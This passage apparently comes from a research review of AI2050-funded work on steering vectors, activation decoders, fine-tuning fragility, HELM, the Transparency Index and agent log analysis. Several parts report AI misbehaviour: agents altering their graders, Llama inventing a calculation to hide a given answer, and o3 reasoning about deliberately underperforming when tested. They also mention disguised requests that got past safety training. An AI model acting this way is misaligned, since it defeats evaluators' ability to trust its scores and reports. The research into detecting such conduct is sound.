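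Developers can predict some of these failures before they use a vector by checking whether the differences from individual examples point the same way. Braun and colleagues found that steering works better when they do, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) confirms this. If the differences point in different directions, their average is a poor summary of the behaviour.

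Activation steering seems to work comparatively well for honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Steering raised the share of honest answers from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, depending on the method. The gains were smaller for questions about statistics.

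Steering has worked much less well for ethical theories. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026), vectors for two rival frameworks tended to move the scores for both in the same direction, if they moved them at all. Written instructions did separate the frameworks. No steering set-up met the standard of usefulness the researchers had set in advance. A vector can evidently change a model's answers without representing the concept it is named after, so a test has to include a rival concept as well as the intended one.

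### Using AI to explain AI

Jacob Steinhardt's project aims to find problems that nobody has thought of yet, whereas in representation engineering a person chooses the concept to look for. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Jacob Steinhardt*, the project will build AI systems that explain other AI systems, and ways to verify the explanations without trusting the systems that produced them.

Steinhardt described one version of the process to Schmidt Sciences. Researchers search a large set of examples for pairs that a model represents almost identically although they mean different things, such as a man proposing to a woman and a woman proposing to a man. They then use a language model to generate hypotheses about what these pairs have in common. The hypotheses are unreliable, so the researchers test each one, largely automatically, and keep those that pass. They can then derive new predictions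 from them. For instance, if an image model ignores the order of objects, it should also confuse the left and right sides of a lane marking. If it does, the researchers have found a general weakness and can be more confident in the hypothesis.

Steinhardt is a co-founder and the chief executive of Transluce, a non-profit research lab that builds public tools for understanding AI systems. Its researchers have also trained models to translate activations into text, which is useful because a model's own description of itself may be incomplete. When Steinhardt once asked a model about himself, it replied that it knew nothing about him, although its activations contained a representation of UC Berkeley, where he works.

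*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent two-part method from the lab. An encoder compares the activations of the model under study with a dictionary of 32,768 learned concepts and keeps only the 16 strongest at each token (a word or piece of a word). A decoder, a modified copy of the same model, receives those concepts and a question in plain English, such as whether the model is using a shortcut. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to pass on information useful for many different questions.

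The first stage of training needs no human explanations. Huang and colleagues split web text into sequences of three 16-token pieces and gave the first two pieces to Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot. The encoder compressed the chatbot's activations on the second piece, and the decoder was trained to predict the third. After training on 72 million tokens, they trained the decoder to answer questions about the chatbot's assumptions about its users.

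One test used 50 dangerous requests in three disguises that had each got past Llama's safety training. When the request was hidden in a story about a dream, the decoder named the dangerous activity 50% of the time. Every other method, including asking Llama itself, did so less than 30% of the time. In another test, the researchers gave Llama the answer to a hard question about prime numbers and told it to pretend it had worked the answer out. When asked afterwards, Llama tended to invent a clever calculation, while the decoder often revealed that Llama had been given the answer.

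But the results show a conflict between accuracy and ease of checking. Limiting the decoder to a few concepts lets a person see what an answer is based on, but removing that limit more than tripled its success rate on the most complicated disguise. The unlimited version was also the best at revealing the hint. The encoder's concepts stopped becoming much clearer at around 100 million tokens, so more data of the same kind may not resolve the conflict.

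Because a plausible explanation can still be wrong, Huang and colleagues checked the decoder's answers against a separate system's descriptions of the active concepts. For example, Llama usually cited the user's safety when it refused harmful requests, but the decoder attributed about half of the refusals to legal liability. A concept connected with legal or formal contexts was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. This only weakly supports the decoder's explanation, because the concept's description also covers full stops and references to future events. The evidence would be more convincing if the concept were rarely active when Llama answered harmless requests.

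The evidence is better for a well-known arithmetic mistake. Llama often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The decoder mentioned dates or times in about 30% of such cases, and concepts related to dates were active in over 90%. Earlier work by Steinhardt and colleagues had found that suppressing neurons associated with dates corrects the error. Removing the supposed cause to see whether the behaviour changes is the most direct way to check this kind of explanation.

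*Predictive Concept Decoders* fits Steinhardt's project description closely, but it has no acknowledgements and remains an unconfirmed paper.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is moving in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that its interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain fully how networks work to safety research that could bring benefits within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to monitor them by reading their output. The team finds that translating activations into text is tractable. It already uses such tools as a basis for production monitors, but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. Huang and colleagues' mixed results, from a much smaller model, are consistent with that judgement.

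### Fragility under further training

Developers pre-train a language model on a huge amount of general text, then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples to make it follow instructions or refuse harmful ones. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, and Steinhardt's one listed output concerns weaknesses in the safeguards on such services. Aditi Raghunathan's group at Carnegie Mellon has studied how ordinary fine-tuning can damage what a model has already learned.

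In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer pre-training makes a model harder to fine-tune. The paper's acknowledgements list an AI2050 grant alongside support from Apple and the US National Science Foundation. They used OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, whose developers had published copies saved at different stages of pre-training. They fine-tuned these copies on the same data, choosing the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment) for each copy, and compared the results.

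Before fine-tuning, more pre-training always improved performance. After fine-tuning, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a standard test of science questions. Its performance was roughly that of a version pre-trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers call this effect "catastrophic overtraining".

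The saved copies came from a single training run in which the learning rate was still falling, which could have affected the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore trained their own small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and let each finish its learning-rate schedule. When they added random noise to the parameters, the same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pre-training. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. They propose that as this sensitivity grows, the extra damage from any later change eventually outweighs what the model gained from extra pre-training.

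The researchers also proved that this happens in a very simple network that learns features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the network's error by σ², but later noise can disrupt the feature, adding about c·σ to the error, where c depends on the amount of noise. If c is 0.5, a feature of strength 2 removes 4 units of error and adds back 1, while a feature of strength 0.2 removes 0.04 and adds back 0.1, so learning the weaker feature increases the network's error once the noise is added.

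A lower learning rate can delay or prevent the damage, but the model may then learn less from fine-tuning.

It is unclear how much this matters for today's models. The researchers saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with up to 3 trillion tokens of pre-training. That may be because it had seen only about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the decline in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, so some widely used models may be closer to the point where the decline begins. But nobody has shown that this point depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters.

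The experiments also measured general abilities and instruction-following, but didn't test whether a model's refusals become more fragile. If refusals do become more fragile, a developer could make a model less safe through a routine update, without any attacker.

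## Evaluation and auditing of models in use

People outside an AI company can rarely look inside its models. To find out whether an update has made a chatbot less safe, most have to send it questions and judge the answers. Percy Liang's AI2050 project has produced much of the fellows' research of this kind.

Schmidt Sciences describes a broader plan for Liang to measure foundation models with their social effects in mind, study how their abilities emerge during training, build more reliable and interpretable models, and rethink their design, considering who ends up holding power. The listed outputs mostly concern measurement, and none presents a new language model or explains how abilities emerge.

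### HELM

The best known is HELM, which Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. It is a grid. The rows are scenarios, or uses of a language model, such as summarising news articles or answering multiple-choice questions about anatomy. The columns are seven kinds of measurement:

- accuracy
- calibration (whether a model is right as often as its confidence implies)
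- robustness (accuracy when the question contains typing errors and similar changes)
- fairness (accuracy when, for example, the dialect changes)
- bias
- toxicity
- efficiency

The researchers covered 98 of the 112 possible combinations of 16 core scenarios with the seven measurements. Another 26 scenarios test particular skills and risks, including disinformation, social bias and the copying of copyrighted text, bringing the total to 42.

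Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) tested 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions, normally with the same instructions and number of worked examples. This required about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 19,500 hours of graphics-processor time for open ones. The original papers for Google's T5 and a model from Anthropic had no tests in common. Before HELM, published results covered on average 17.9% of its core scenarios for each model, and HELM raised this to 96%. The earlier figure is low partly because HELM included several scenarios on which nobody had tested any of these models.

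In 2022, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 ranked first for accuracy, robustness and fairness. Anthropic's model ranked in the top three on all of these measures, with a tenth as many parameters as a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA. The Microsoft and NVIDIA model scored 72.6% on questions about stories, but only 38.9% when the wording was altered. The format of a test could matter even more. On one multiple-choice test, Meta's OPT scored 79.1% when given each answer separately, and 30.2%, close to guessing, when given all the answers together with some worked examples.

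Several risks were greater in the more accurate models. In a test of social bias, only the three most accurate models leaned towards common prejudices when answering ambiguous questions. More accurate models also reproduced more copyrighted text word for word. A ranking by accuracy alone would not have shown these risks. Liang and colleagues gave no overall score because the best model depends on how it will be used. Someone putting a model on a phone, for example, would care more about efficiency.

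These models are now obsolete, but the grid has been easy to extend. Stanford CRFM, the research centre that Liang directs, released the smaller HELM Lite in December 2023 and a version for models that handle images as well as text in May 2024. HELM Safety, which is meant to standardise safety tests across models, followed in November 2024. By then the centre had also announced Cybench, a separate framework that measures models' cybersecurity abilities and risks. In February 2025, Stanford HAI announced a medical version of HELM, built with doctors, on its *foundation models* page.

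HELM is on Liang's list of AI2050 outputs, and its paper acknowledges AI2050 support, though Google also helped fund the work. The only later version on the list is one for models that generate images.

### Scoring the companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose about their models, whereas HELM measures the models themselves. The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. They cover the data, labour and computing that go into a model, the model itself, and what happens after release.

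One indicator is whether the company names its compute provider, the owner of the machines on which it trained the model. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure. In 2025 it named no provider and didn't earn the point, although nine of the 13 companies did. On some indicators, a company can also earn the point by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

Two researchers score every answer separately and discuss any disagreement. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the researchers agreed 89.4% of the time before discussion. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

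| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' search of public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports by the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven company reports, six by the researchers | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the Index, because the companies' reports disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. This is unusually direct evidence that a research project changed what AI companies do, although some of the new information was only that a company used no human labour to create its data.

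The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because Wan and colleagues made the questions stricter, replaced 55 of them, left only nine unchanged, and added companies that had never taken part. Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse. Meta fell from 60 to 31, and it published no technical report for Llama 4. IBM rose from 64 to 95 on the stricter questions, so a high score was possible.

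The average score of the six companies included in all three editions rose from about 36 in 2023 to about 43 in 2025. Over the same period, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in that group to the bottom two.

Disclosing information about a model doesn't make it safe. IBM earned a point for publishing its model's results on seven kinds of risk, including 0.81 out of 1 for avoiding leaks of personal information, and worse results would have earned the same point. Wan and colleagues don't claim that transparency ensures safety. They call it "an instrumental good", meaning it is useful for reaching other goals. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives examples: businesses need information to judge whether a model is safe to build on, policymakers need it to write sensible rules, and consumers need it to seek redress for harm.

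That is a good reason to want disclosure, but a high score on the Index isn't evidence that a model is safe. The Index is more useful for showing where safety information is missing. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four published tests of the risks when they released the model. Three showed how well their safeguards worked. Companies also disclosed the least about computing power for the models that probably used the most.

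The first edition is a listed output. The 2024 edition, by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, and the 2025 edition are unconfirmed.

### Checking the citations of AI search engines

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) carried out a smaller project, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, on four finished products that answer questions in prose and cite web pages. They sent each product 1,450 queries, including old Google searches, essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam and new Reddit posts. They submitted the Reddit questions as soon as they were posted, so that the products couldn't just copy the replies.

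Thirty-four trained raters then checked the answers against the cited pages. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence. Suppose an answer has three sentences, and the first has three citations while the others have none. If two of the citations each fully support the first sentence and the third citation is irrelevant, recall is one third and precision is two thirds.

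| Service | Recall | Precision | Usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations were accurate. The raters found YouChat's answers the most useful, although its citations were the worst on both measures. Liu and colleagues report a strong negative correlation between citation accuracy and usefulness, but with only four services the result is no more than suggestive. They attribute it to some services copying closely from their sources. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat repeated statements about biological evolution, which were correctly cited but irrelevant.

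The raters judged whether a source supported a sentence, not whether the sentence was true. The answers date from February and March 2023, so the percentages don't describe today's products. The method is still usable but slow, because each answer with citations took a rater about four minutes. This is a listed output and an acknowledged paper.

### How tests go out of date

A test is less informative if its answers were in a model's training data. HELM could not determine how much this had affected its results, because developers rarely document their training data fully. The Transparency Index gives a point to companies that measure and publish the overlap between their training data and their tests, but none earned it in 2025.

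Publishing a test lets people check it more easily, but it also makes cheating easier. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) studied this by training models on the test questions from all ten HELM Lite scenarios, which range from medicine and law to translation and mathematics.

Tests also go out of date because models improve. Dan Hendrycks co-led Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues published the exam in January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%. Later models have scored much higher, particularly when they could use tools, so the early results don't reflect what current models can do.

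The exam's makers have revised the set of questions since its first release. The exam's link to Hendrycks's fellowship is unconfirmed.

### Reading the record behind a score

Tests that grade only an AI agent's final answer leave out the steps it took to get there, which may number in the thousands. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should also read the log, the full record of what an agent was told, what it did and how its work was graded. Jacob Steinhardt is a co-author, but the paper is unconfirmed.

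Logs of an agent's actions can show that its score is too high. Agents in cybersecurity tests have found the solutions in online blogs, and other agents have altered the code that graded them. Logs can also reveal dangerous failures that the score doesn't distinguish from minor ones. For example, a coding agent gets a fail whether it makes a small typing error or deletes a whole branch of a project.

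The paper's main example is τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer service desk. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to look up and change bookings while following the airline's written policy. Kirgis and colleagues tested 13 models and measured the share of tasks each completed in all five attempts.

The researchers looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Language models then read the logs and judged whether the grading was fair, and the researchers checked each suspect task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had errors in the database or the grading.

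Without the faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply that agents consistently passed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks, so nearly half of the original test measured its designers' mistakes. But the search for faults concentrated on tasks that agents failed and would probably have missed faults that made a task too easy, so the 40% figure may not be accurate either.

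The logs also showed differences between models with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer pressed the airline's agent to break the rules. On these tasks, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade, although their overall scores were roughly equal.

Language models also make mistakes when reading the logs, so using them for this brings back part of the original problem. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a record is much easier than carrying out the whole task, and they recommend checking a sample against human judgements. This seems right for behaviour as visible as an improper refund, but it is less reassuring for behaviour that people would also find hard to recognise.

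### Limits of testing from outside

Even a sound, honestly scored test covers only the situations its designers thought of. SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, runs automated checks on an agent's solutions to software problems. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that the software's maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass. "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) likewise warns that a model with poor results may suit a particular job once it has been fine-tuned for that job.

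Comparing finished models is also a weak way to find out why they behave as they do. In HELM, two of the strongest models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, were the only large ones trained to follow instructions. Liang and colleagues took this as a sign that such training helps. It may well help, but the two models also differed from the rest in their data and other parts of their training. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without instruction training, much as Raghunathan's group varied only the length of pre-training in its own small models.

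Models that behave differently because they are being tested are the hardest to evaluate. Kirgis and colleagues cite a log in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should therefore get some wrong. In another, it considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so evaluators could not have detected this from its score alone. They could find both cases in the logs because o3 had written down its reasoning, but this method would miss a model that made the same decision without writing it down.
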